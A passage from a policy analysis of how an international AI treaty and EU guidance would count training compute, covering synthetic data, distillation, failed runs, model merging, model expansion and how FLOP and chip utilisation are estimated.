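Part of the objection still stands, because the Commission exempts failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer throws away. A developer might generate ten candidate datasets, test them on small models and use only the best. The other nine count if they are discarded data, but classing them as failed experiments would exempt them and cut the declared generation compute by 90%. The Commission's annex also has no rule for a dataset that trains several models, so it is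 unclear whether each model's total should include all the compute used to generate the dataset or only a share.

An inspector cannot settle these questions from the finished dataset alone. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it. The inspector also couldn't work out the compute from the amount of text, since one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100. To count the compute used for generation, a treaty would have to require developers to log it when they generate the text, perhaps a year before anyone declares the training run that uses it.

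Under the Commission's exemption for public data, a developer could publish its own synthetic dataset and then train on it, and the 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the earlier example would not count. Those who would count all three amounts of compute would prevent this by excluding anything the same developer had just released from the exemption for free resources. That works for a single company, but in a treaty between states the exclusion would also have to cover partners, because one company could publish a dataset for another in the same country to use.

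There is good reason to exempt free resources, since the compute behind them has already been used, everyone has the same access to them, and tracing them would heavily burden small developers. But exempting public model weights would undo much of the purpose of counting teachers under a treaty. The most obvious teachers for a developer that can no longer train a model above 10^24 FLOP are older models of that size with public weights.

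### Teachers owned by someone else

A developer that uses another company's model as a teacher often cannot calculate even the compute used to run it. The developer can count the tokens it bought, but it also needs the number of weights, which many companies keep secret. Records from its own chips don't help, because the teacher ran on someone else's. According to Erben and colleagues, UltraFeedback, a dataset developers use to teach models which answers people prefer, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. The lobbying submission raises a similar problem for companies that modify other firms' models, because under the EU's code of practice, as then drafted, a provider would report its training compute to the authorities but not to these companies.

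A treaty's technical body could take the teacher's compute from one state's declaration, add it to the student's, and tell the second state only whether the total was within the limit. Developers would then need a ruling before they could plan a run. The arrangement might also reveal the teacher's compute, which it was designed to keep secret, since a developer could ask about runs of several sizes and work out the figure from which ones the body refused.

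The problem is harder when the teacher's owner never agreed to the distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (February 2026) describes this "adversarial distillation" as a growing concern. The Forum accepts that developers distil their own models, or allow others to, for legitimate reasons such as making smaller versions. It worries that malicious actors could copy a model's core abilities without its safety measures.

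If a treaty counted the teacher's training compute, a developer that had taken outputs without permission would have a further reason to hide it. Most of the evidence would be in customer records held by a rival, the company that runs the teacher. Suppose a Chinese developer declares a student at 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and an American company alleges that the student learned from its own model, trained before the treaty with 2 × 10^25. If the teacher's training counts, the student's total is more than twenty times the limit. The American company has a commercial interest in that finding. To judge the claim, the technical body would need access to the American company's account logs as well as the Chinese developer's training data. If only the student's training counts, the allegation may still matter as a breach of contract, but it doesn't affect whether the student is within the limit.

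### Double counting and the open loophole

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only student models that fall below it. This could get around a law whose duties begin when a model goes on the market. Under a treaty ban, the secret teacher would itself be illegal, so the loophole would apply only to teachers that are lawful or beyond the treaty's reach, such as those trained before it took effect, those with special authorisation and those from states that never joined.

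It also remains open for groups of smaller teachers. A developer could train ten models at 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, each specialising in a field such as mathematics or programming, then train a student of the same size on all their outputs. If the teachers' compute does not count, every run would be lawful under the draft, even though the student would draw on 9 × 10^24 FLOP of teacher training. It is uncertain whether the student would be as capable as one model trained with ten times the limit. But if a treaty relies on compute because nobody can predict abilities in advance, its drafters should not assume that the student would be less capable.

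The usual objection to counting a teacher's compute is double counting, since a teacher with twenty students would add its compute to twenty totals. This would be wrong for a shared national budget, but a limit on each model is meant to capture how much compute went into that model, so the same operations can properly count toward more than one total. The error is counting them twice in the same total, as with DeepSeek's shared base, and a treaty could prevent that by counting each training run only once per student.

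A more serious problem is that the rule would add as much compute to a student trained on a single page of a teacher's writing as to one that learned everything from that teacher. Erben and colleagues consider it exceptionally difficult to work out how much of a teacher's training compute is reflected in the quality of its data, so there is no reliable way to count only a fair share toward the student's total. Teachers also have their own teachers, and the public web contains text from many large models, so applying the rule to the whole chain would put almost any new language model over the limit.

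Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies that avoid adding up the whole chain. The first would apply the rules for large models to any student whose teacher is above the threshold. That is reasonable for reporting duties, but in a treaty ban it would prohibit even a tiny model for sorting email if it had learned from an older, larger one. The second would lower the threshold for students in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. Using their estimate of a tenfold saving, the draft agreement's limit for a distilled model would fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23.

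The lower limit suits a treaty better because inspectors would need to know only that distillation took place, not a rival's secret figures. However, the estimate behind it is weak, and the treaty would have to define how much teacher-made data makes a model count as a student. If the line were 10% of training tokens, a developer that estimated its share at 9% and an inspector who estimated it at 11% would apply limits that differ by a factor of ten. Such disagreements would matter much less if the limit fell gradually as the share rose, although someone would still have to estimate the share.

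## Do failed runs, restarts and experiments count?

Developers also use a lot of compute on training that leaves nothing in the finished model's weights. When a chip fails during a run, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. If training goes wrong, perhaps because of bad data, the developer may return to an earlier checkpoint and discard days of work (a rollback). It may also abandon a run entirely. Before a large run, it usually trains small models to test its plans, and it may complete several large runs and release only the best.

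A counting rule that works for one of these cases may work badly for another. The table compares three sets of guidance with the draft agreement. Many entries are inferences from general wording, because the lists of what to count don't mention crashes or rollbacks.

| Compute used on | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work lost in a crash | No rule, probably excluded | No rule | No rule, probably excluded | No rule, probably counted |
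| Work undone by a rollback | No rule | Unclear | Probably excluded | No rule, probably counted |
| An abandoned full run | Probably excluded | Excluded | Excluded | A separate run with its own limit |
| Small trial runs | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded | Excluded | A large-scale search is a training run |
| Full runs that lost to a better one | No rule | Excluded | Excluded | Separate runs with their own limits |

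### How much compute is at stake

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three AI companies' spending on research and development compute with the cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

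Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu converted the FLOP estimate for each released model into chip-hours and priced each hour at $1.50 to $3.00. They matched the spending to models released about three months later.

The OpenAI figure, about $500 million out of $5 billion in 2024, has a weaker basis. Epoch AI took the total from press reports about investor documents, which included projections for the last quarter. It also assumed that OpenAI was spreading its research compute bill over two years, which doubled that part of the total from $1 billion to $2 billion.

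MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind them.

These figures are shares of spending, but a treaty would count operations. Chips do less arithmetic per dollar in research than in a final run, because they sit idle between experiments and some jobs fail. If OpenAI's other work achieved half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of the operations. Counting all the research toward the released models' totals would still multiply those totals by nearly six. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a developer with the same ratio could use only about 1.75 × 10^23 FLOP on the final run.

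A treaty is unlikely to go that far, since much of this research serves several models or none. Denain and Wu don't separate failed runs from experiments, so their figures can't show how much compute developers waste.

### Crashes and rollbacks

Suppose a developer needs 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP of useful training, which takes thirty days. It saves a checkpoint every three hours and loses an average of an hour and a half of work in each of twenty crashes. Repeating the thirty lost hours adds about 4%, so the chips perform 1.01 × 10^24 operations in all.

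An estimate based on the model's size and the amount of training text gives 9.7 × 10^23 if the developer counts each token once. An estimate based on chips and running time includes the repeated work. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is 9.9 × 10^23. The run is lawful on that figure, but only because averaging the two estimates happens to leave out half of the repeated work.

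Under the European Commission's general rule, work lost in a crash probably doesn't count, because it contributes nothing to the model's capabilities. However, one of the Commission's formulas uses the number of forward passes "made during training", and an inspector who read this literally would also count the passes repeated after a crash.

Both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exempt "recomputation", but by this they mean recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them, to save memory. The Forum exempts this because the extra operations don't make the model more capable, which is also true of work repeated after a crash. The Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, which would cover the crashes in this example.

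An inspector applying the draft agreement could reach the opposite answer and count the lost steps. Scher and colleagues require only that a training run optimise a model's parameters, and the lost steps did so until the chip failed.

Rollbacks are less clear, because the chips worked properly and the developer chose to discard the result. The Forum excludes "discarded versions or branches", which seems to cover training that the developer has undone. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches, but they count the final training run, and a rollback happens during that run. A developer could exploit the exclusion by continuing from one checkpoint five times with different data, keeping the best continuation and describing the other four as rollbacks.

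Restarts also make it harder to tell where a run ends. If each run has its own limit, a developer could stop at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, report a crash, and resume from the checkpoint as a "new" run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how compute providers could help regulate AI, describes a similar tactic, in which a customer trains a model in successive parts through different providers or accounts. A treaty should count training resumed from a checkpoint as part of the original run, whatever caused the interruption.

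### Trial runs and searches over settings

Before a large run, developers have to choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They often train many small models with different values and use the results to predict what will work at full scale.

Erben and colleagues leave these experiments out because they see them as contributing to general progress in the field, like earlier published research. The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research as an example. That wording works less well for automated searches, because if software compares a thousand trial models and passes the best settings straight to the final run, it isn't obvious that any human has learnt a lesson.

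The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is stricter. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", but it doesn't define "large-scale". Suppose a developer trains 120 trial models with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each. Each run is too small to need declaring on its own, but if the trials count as a single search, they total 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft would ban that search even though each model used less than a hundredth of the limit.

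The draft doesn't explicitly require the developer to count the search toward the final run. A search of 3 × 10^23 FLOP followed by a final run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP would probably be two lawful runs. A per-model count that included the search would total 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

One reason to monitor experiments, even if they don't count toward the model's total, is that they produce better methods, and the draft restricts AI research directly as well as limiting training. Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on a list kept by the technical body. This requirement doesn't apply to a small trial on its own, but it does apply to a search whose trials together count as one large run.

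### Choosing the best of several runs

Two runs with the same settings and data can produce slightly different models, because the weights start at random values and the software shuffles the data. A developer could complete ten runs and release the best model. The other nine runs did not fail in the ordinary sense, and the developer needed them for comparison.

All ten runs would count by analogy with the European Commission's rule on rejected synthetic samples, although that rule applies only to data. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude the nine rejected models as discarded versions.

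Choosing the best of several training runs probably adds little to a model's general ability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that prediction error varies randomly by 1% between runs. If that figure is a standard deviation and the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs would have about 1.5% less error than the average. Under their scaling law, a single run could achieve the same improvement with about 11% more compute. Counting the compute from all ten runs would therefore greatly overstate the chosen model's ability. But individual skills may vary more than average error does, and a developer looking for one dangerous ability could choose the run that happened to produce it.

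The Forum has a related rule for variants of a single base model. If several of them exceed a threshold, the developer would have to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months. That saves paperwork under a disclosure law, but under a ban each variant over the limit would be a breach.

### Capability or effort

If the count is meant to predict what the finished model can do, there is good reason to leave out wasted compute. Two developers could train equally capable models on the same data, and counting wasted compute might make one model illegal because its developer's chips crashed more often. A country with less reliable chips would get less useful training out of the same limit. Developers also couldn't calculate their totals in advance, and being able to do so was one of the main reasons for limiting compute.

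Counting abandoned runs could also discourage caution. A developer that noticed worrying behaviour halfway through a run would be less willing to stop if the compute already used reduced the amount allowed for a replacement run.

A treaty might instead aim to limit how hard a state can try to build a more capable model. More attempts give a developer more chances to find a better method or an unusually capable model, so failed attempts belong in the total. Counting them also means that a developer gains nothing by calling a successful run a failure. Some researchers who criticise the Forum's guidance argue that excluding discarded branches lets developers hide large parts of the development process from oversight, and they want itemised reports of compute.

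A broad count is also easier to check at first. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that the total compute a customer uses is an upper bound on the compute used by any single job. If a facility's total is below the limit, inspectors don't need to know which runs failed. But 1,600 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10^24 FLOP in about eighteen days, and after that inspectors would have to separate the runs.

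The draft's limit fits better with a count that leaves out failed runs and experiments, because Scher and colleagues compare it with published estimates for existing models, which usually leave them out. Including them would make the same limit much stricter. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes a far higher limit of 10^27 FLOP, counts the training compute of a single network "as customarily reported". That count probably leaves out failed runs too, but a treaty that relied on custom would let developers change the count by changing what they report.

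A treaty could apply the 10^24 limit to the training that produced the finished weights and set a separate, higher cap on all training at a facility. The second cap would limit repeated attempts without making a model illegal because of a few broken chips.

### When a failed run's weights come back

The case for excluding an abandoned run disappears if the developer keeps the weights and uses them later. Suppose it abandons a run after 6 × 10^23 FLOP, then resumes training from the saved weights a year later and uses another 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

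Under the European Commission's rule on reused weights, the total is 1.3 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would probably reach the same figure, because the earlier updates now contribute to the final model. The Frontier Model Forum's reason for excluding discarded branches no longer applies, because the final model now includes information from the abandoned run. (Combining weights from several runs raises further problems.)

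In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues define pre-training as the run in which a model's parameters are "initially optimized". On a literal reading, the abandoned run was the model's pre-training and the second run is post-training. The second run is then seven times over the 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training, if that limit covers new models. If it doesn't, the two runs are lawful when compute is counted per run but breach the agreement when it is counted per model.

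A developer could also use the abandoned model as a teacher to train a student model. Under the Commission's exemption for parent models, the 6 × 10^23 FLOP used in the failed run would not count toward the student's total.

*Article IV* requires states to declare runs of this size in advance, so a developer couldn't easily hide the first run. It could, however, deny that the second run started from the first run's weights. Deleting the checkpoints in front of inspectors wouldn't rule out reuse, because another copy might exist. A treaty could instead presume that a later run of the same design reuses the abandoned weights, unless the developer lets inspectors confirm at the start that the new weights are random.

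## How is a model merged from several runs counted?

Developers can also build one model by combining the weights of several, which takes very little compute. Averaging four models with 100 billion weights each needs fewer than 10^12 operations, which one H100 could finish in under a second. Almost all of the merged model's compute therefore comes from earlier training, and the rules differ on how much of that training to count.

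### Ways of combining weights

The simplest method is to average checkpoints from a single run. Performance fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next during pre-training, and averaging the latest few smooths this out. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that averaging raised a model's scores on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points for most of pre-training, and that the final base model was an average. Developers usually get a similar benefit by lowering the learning rate towards the end of a run. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) found that averaged checkpoints could match a model trained with that extra phase.

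A developer can also copy a model, train the copies (called branches) separately and average the resulting models. For *Limite 1B* (2026), researchers trained three branches of a small model on the same data with different settings, and the averaged model scored higher on a mathematics test than any single branch. Branches can also learn from different data, such as mathematics in one and computer code in another. But averaging fails if the models have too little in common. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), averages of independently pre-trained models did little better than random guessing.

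Another method produces a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, whereas an ordinary language model uses all of them. Each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. A developer can take one expert from each existing model, average the remaining weights and train the router. The developer can also start from a single model, copy its blocks several times and keep training until the copies specialise, which engineers call upcycling.

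Developers can also enlarge a trained model, a technique known as model expansion. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 14-layer model, stacking two copies of it to make 28 layers, and then continuing training. Finally, a new run can start from existing weights without changing the model's size (weight initialisation), as fine-tuning does.

### Three counting rules

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model with 6 × 10^23 FLOP and makes four copies. It trains each copy on a different subject, using another 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP per copy, then combines the four copies into one model. The table shows how three possible rules would apply to the combined model if each model's total were limited to 10^24 FLOP.

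| Rule | Calculation | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum everything | 4 × (6 × 10^23 + 1.5 × 10^23) | 3 × 10^24 | Over the limit |
| Sum, but count a shared base once | 6 × 10^23 + 4 × 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Over the limit |
| Take only the largest component | 6 × 10^23 + 1.5 × 10^23 | 7.5 × 10^23 | Under the limit |

Summing the compute behind every merged model counts the base model's pre-training four times, though it happened only once. The rule makes even less sense for checkpoint averaging. A developer that averaged the last ten checkpoints of a 9 × 10^23 FLOP run would have a total close to 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

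Counting the base once gives the number of operations the chips performed, so it is the only one of these totals an inspector could match to hardware logs. Counting only the largest component leaves out 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP that helped produce the final weights.

The MIRI draft has no rule for merging. Even if averaging counts as a training run, it uses far too little compute to need declaring. In the example, each branch would break the draft's 10^23 FLOP limit on post-training, if that limit covers new models. But the developer could instead train seven branches of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every run would then be lawful, and training the merged model would have taken 1.23 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

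### Two answers from the EU

The European Commission tells providers to include the compute used to train all the weights they combine, whether by merging, averaging or starting from an existing model. It doesn't say whether to count a shared base only once. Counting it once is the natural reading, since the base was trained only once, and makes the total in the example 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues recommend adding up the unique compute when models are averaged, counting a shared base once. For models built from existing ones in other ways, including as a mixture of experts, they recommend counting the compute of the largest component. The four branches would therefore count as 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if averaged, but only 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, plus a little for training the router, if combined as a mixture of experts. A developer over the limit could get under it by combining the same branches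 as a mixture of experts instead of averaging them.

They give the example of a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts. Adding up the training compute gives 10^26 FLOP, while their recommended rule gives 10^25. They justify the lower figure by comparing the result to an ensemble, in which several complete models run side by side and software picks among them or their answers. They don't add up the compute for an ensemble because ensembling changes no weights. They also think an ensemble rarely has abilities that all its members lack.

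Erben and colleagues concede that developers could use the rule to "hide" FLOP by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They see no evidence that this would become common, and recommend the rule as a practical default that regulators could revisit. Yet they add the compute together when a developer trains separate text and image models and then fuses them, and it is hard to see why two merged text models should count for less.

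Under a ban, the largest-component rule would permit models that the treaty was written to prevent. A developer could train fifty branches of 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP each from the same base, merge them into a mixture-of-experts model, and declare 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP, even though the total was about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How much ability does merging add?

The argument for a lower count is that merging adds compute faster than it adds ability, and the evidence supports this for averaging. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports training nine specialist versions of each of several base models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, and merging them in different combinations to produce 10,866 models. Prediction error fell as specialists were added, but the remaining gain shrank roughly in proportion to one over the number merged. Five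 specialists gave about 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave 90%.

Wang and colleagues explain this pattern statistically. Each specialist's weights differ from the base model's partly in a direction all the specialists share and partly in directions unique to that specialist. Averaging the weights cancels out the unique differences, much as averaging repeated measurements reduces random error, but less remains to cancel with each specialist added. A ninth specialist therefore improves the merged model's ability much less than the second did, though it adds as much to the compute total.

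Mixture-of-experts models keep more of what the branches learned. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) started from a model with 7 billion weights and trained four specialists in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) combined a general model of the same size with specialists in mathematics, code and educational text. Each group compared its combined model with plain averaging and with a single model trained on all the data. The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a column because the groups used different tests.

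| Model | Morrison and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 36.9 |
| Branches averaged | 6.5 or 36.9 | 39.6 or 42.2 |
| Branches joined as a mixture of experts | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| One model trained on all the data | 47.8 or 50.5 | 46.3 with equal compute, 51.5 with double |

Averaging can go badly wrong. The averaged model scored 6.5 when its branches had received extra training on large specialised datasets before fine-tuning, which left their weights too far apart. Without that extra training, the average scored 36.9.

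In another test, Shi and colleagues started from a stronger model and compared their method with ordinary continued training at equal training compute. The mixture of experts scored 52.8 and the ordinary model 49.8, but the mixture used 2.5 times as much compute per answer.

Operations spent on separate branches thus seem worth about as much as operations in one continuous run, provided the developer joins the branches as a mixture of experts. Awkwardly, the rules that Erben and colleagues propose give the lower count to the method that preserves more ability. The evidence is limited because the models were small, and Shi and colleagues trained each branch on at most a twentieth as many tokens as the base. Neither experiment resembles the case of ten large models. But a treaty that counted only the largest component would rely on a loss of ability that these experiments did not find.

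Upcycling gives better grounds for a discount. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that the longer a developer had trained the original model, the better the upcycled model started and the more slowly it improved afterwards. Beyond a certain amount of further training, starting from scratch was more efficient. By their formula, that point comes at about 4 billion tokens for an original model with a billion weights. A full count would then include old training that no longer helps, but a developer near the limit could avoid this by starting from scratch.

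### The model-expansion loophole

Enlarging a model can save 20–76% of compute, depending on the technique, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. They reproduce one comparison in which the enlarged model needed about half as much compute to match an ordinary one, even though training the small starting model took only 1% of the total. *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion* (2025) also reports significant savings from starting with a model of one layer or none.

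Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways a developer could exploit this. One works like the fine-tuning loophole: the original training and the expansion each stay below the limit, but their total exceeds it. A per-model count adds the two stages together, which puts the model over the limit, and they think the AI Act would probably count both.

The developer could also keep total compute below the limit and use expansion to match a model trained above it. If expansion halves the compute needed, a model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would match one trained from scratch with 1.8 × 10^24. No way of adding up the stages would catch this. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose a lower threshold for expanded models, of 5 × 10^24 FLOP in the EU or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. The same reductions would lower the MIRI draft's limit to 5 × 10^23 or 2 × 10^23.

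The cautious figure is weakly supported, because the 76% saving came from an image-recognition model. The largest saving for a language model in the same experiments was about 60%. A lower limit would also apply to a developer that added a single layer, and it would single out one efficiency gain among many. The draft deals with the others by restricting research and letting the technical body change the limits. If most developers already use expansion, the lower limit would effectively become the ordinary one.

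Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers build a model by enlarging a smaller one. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) lists several models made this way and calls the practice an "open secret" that reports on frontier models acknowledge only indirectly.

Expansion also blurs the draft's distinction between old and new models. Suppose a developer takes a public model that used 3 × 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, doubles its layers and trains it with another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That run uses nine times the post-training limit if the enlarged model counts as old, but falls within the limit of 10^24 FLOP if it counts as new. The draft should treat a model as old if any of its starting weights come from an old model. Otherwise, developers could use expansion to get ten times as much compute for improving the models the draft is meant to freeze.

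### Components from several firms or states

Shi and colleagues designed their method for organisations that want to build a model together without sharing data. Each organisation trains its own expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, and someone joins the experts later. The researchers trained and joined all the experts themselves, but the procedure would be the same if the organisations were in different countries.

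Suppose four states each host one branch from the worked example and declare it at 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A company in a fifth state downloads the branches and merges them on an ordinary server. If a shared base counts once, the merged model is over the limit, although the company has done almost no training and the four developers may not have known its plans. Counting only the largest component avoids this problem, because any combination of lawful models is lawful and no state needs another's exact figure. A treaty that counted all the branches would have to make somebody responsible for the total. The best candidate is the company that merges them, since it knows which components it used, but it could check the total only if the other states released their figures.

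The total can also change after release. Users of a FlexOlmo model can remove an expert without retraining. The model in the example is lawful with two branches, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, but a third brings it to 1.05 × 10^24, over the threshold. A developer could publish the base and branches as separate files and leave users to assemble them. The treaty would need a rule on whether to count everything a developer offers together or only the model that someone runs.

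Merging also lets a developer add many small, undeclared updates faster, because the branches can be trained at the same time. A hundred of the largest clusters the draft allows outside monitored facilities, costing about $50 million in total, could train a hundred branches with 9 × 10^21 FLOP each within a week at peak speed. One cluster would need nearly two years. Averaging the hundred branches only once would probably waste most of that work, given the diminishing returns Wang and colleagues measured. The developer could instead use federated learning, which means repeatedly averaging the branches and sending the result back to every cluster for more training. Shi and colleagues note that few developers train language models this way, because synchronising the clusters adds a lot of overhead and the results tend to be worse.

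### Weights of unknown origin

A file of averaged weights doesn't list the models that went into it. Many public models have poorly documented histories, and Wang and colleagues say the post-training of some models they merged is partly opaque. An inspector may be unable to tell how much compute each model took or whether the models share a base model.

Averages of independently pre-trained models barely work, so an averaged model that performs well almost certainly comes from branches of a common base. Knowing this helps in choosing a counting rule, but not in determining how much compute went into the base or the branches.

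A treaty could require developers to name every parent model in their declarations, and let them count a shared base only once if they can document it. Undocumented components would each count in full, even if that meant counting some training twice. If nobody can establish how much compute a component used, the technical body could refuse to approve further training on the merged model. Developers would usually still have an alternative, because training a new model up to the limit would be fairly cheap.

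## How accurately can training compute be measured?

Two parties that agree on a counting rule still have to work out how many operations a training run took. Developers rarely count operations as the chips perform them. They estimate the total either from the model's size and the amount of training data (an architecture-based estimate) or from the number of chips and how long they ran (a hardware-based estimate). Erben and colleagues stress that both methods are approximate, because driver settings and the way software compiles for a particular chip also affect the true number. With good records the error can be a few per cent, but a wrong formula or a guessed input can make the estimate wrong by a factor of two or more.

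### The architecture-based estimate

The usual formula is the same one used for fine-tuning:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The six is the number of operations that training performs on each weight for each token. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the weight by a number from the previous layer and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass needs two calculations for each weight, one to work out how a change in the weight would alter the error and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. Each takes a multiplication and an addition, so the backward pass adds four operations. Updating the weight adds very little, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, because developers usually update the weights only once per large batch of text.

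The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion weights, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

It's easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. The token count must include repeats. Another of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion weights, trained 164 times over a dataset of only 61 billion tokens. It processed about 10 trillion tokens in total, and the training took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting each token once would give a total 164 times too low. Some software also counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves the count.

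In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights active for each token should count. Using all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights in the formula, instead of the 37 billion active ones, would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too high and well above the EU threshold. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, automatically uses the total number of weights whenever the active number is missing, which can cause this error.

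The formula also leaves out part of the computation in attention, the mechanism that compares each token with earlier ones in the same text. These comparisons take more operations as the text gets longer, although the number of weights stays the same. If a model represents each token as a list of *d* numbers (the model's width), a typical layer has about 12*d*² weights and so needs about 24*d*² operations per token in the forward pass. In a text of *L* tokens, the comparisons add about 2*Ld* operations per token on average. The formula therefore misses operations equal to roughly *L*/(12*d*) of those it counts.

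For a model with a width of 16,384, that fraction is 4% for texts of 8,000 tokens and 67% for texts of 131,000 tokens. Most training uses the shorter lengths. Erben and colleagues report that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, with only about 5% of the training on texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for that model, which is about 6% too low compared with the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

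The Commission's guidance could allow much larger errors. Developers may use the simple formula for a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) if the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Almost any language model meets this condition, since even for a context of 131,000 tokens it needs only to have many more than about 11,000 parameters. The derivation above suggests using the model's width in this comparison instead of its number of parameters. A developer that trained entirely on very long texts could meet the Commission's condition and still leave 40% of the operations out of its count.

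### The hardware-based estimate

The second formula needs no information about the model:

training compute = chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed can be calculated from its design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers, shows the calculation for the H100. The chip has 132 processors, and the matrix units in each can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that makes 989 trillion FLOP/s. Other parts of the chip can run at 1.98 billion cycles a second, and using that figure by mistake would raise the total by 8%.

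The Commission gives the example of a language model trained for 370,000 H100-hours. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.32 × 10^24 operations in that time. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The table shows how the total changes with that assumption. The last column applies the same calculation to a run of 560,000 H100-hours.

| Assumed utilisation | 370,000 H100-hours | 560,000 H100-hours |
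|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.3 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^23 |
| 45% | 5.9 × 10^23 | 9.0 × 10^23 |
| 50% | 6.6 × 10^23 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 55% | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

All four assumptions are plausible for a large, well-run training job, and whether the longer run exceeds the draft agreement's limit depends on which one is used.

For the Commission's example, even 40% utilisation may be too high. The model has only a billion weights, so by the architecture-based formula it would have needed about 108 trillion tokens to use 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The other language models in the annex were trained on 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. If this one was trained on 36 trillion, its total was 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP and its utilisation was about 16%. The chips may also have done other work in those hours, such as running a teacher model. The Commission does not compare the two methods for this model, and on these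 figures their results could differ by a factor of three.

### How much utilisation varies

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or other chips, and because some calculations can't start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group fills gaps in its database of models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%. Epoch AI's older guide cites 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

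Utilisation can be much lower in ordinary jobs. Nvidia reviewed a group of its own large clusters and found that training utilisation averaged about 20% over two weeks. Applying a standard figure of 40% to a job like that would count twice as many operations as the chips performed.

Small software mistakes can have effects just as large. Pedersen and colleagues describe a robotics model training on 256 H100s with unexpectedly low utilisation because someone had left a debugging option on. The option made the chips wait while ordinary processors checked every exchange of data. Switching it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold. An inspector could not have detected the difference from the number of chips, their type and their running time.

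An outsider can't yet reliably calculate utilisation from a cluster's specifications, so it has to come from measurements of the run itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this calculation among the open research problems.

### Measuring utilisation on the chip

Training software usually calculates utilisation by applying an architecture-based formula to the number of tokens the model processes per second. Any mistake in the formula carries over into a hardware-based estimate that uses this figure, so that estimate is not independent of an architecture-based one.

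Pedersen and colleagues tested a different approach, using counters built into the chip. One counter records the share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are busy. Multiplying that share by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed gives utilisation, and the calculation requires no information about the model.

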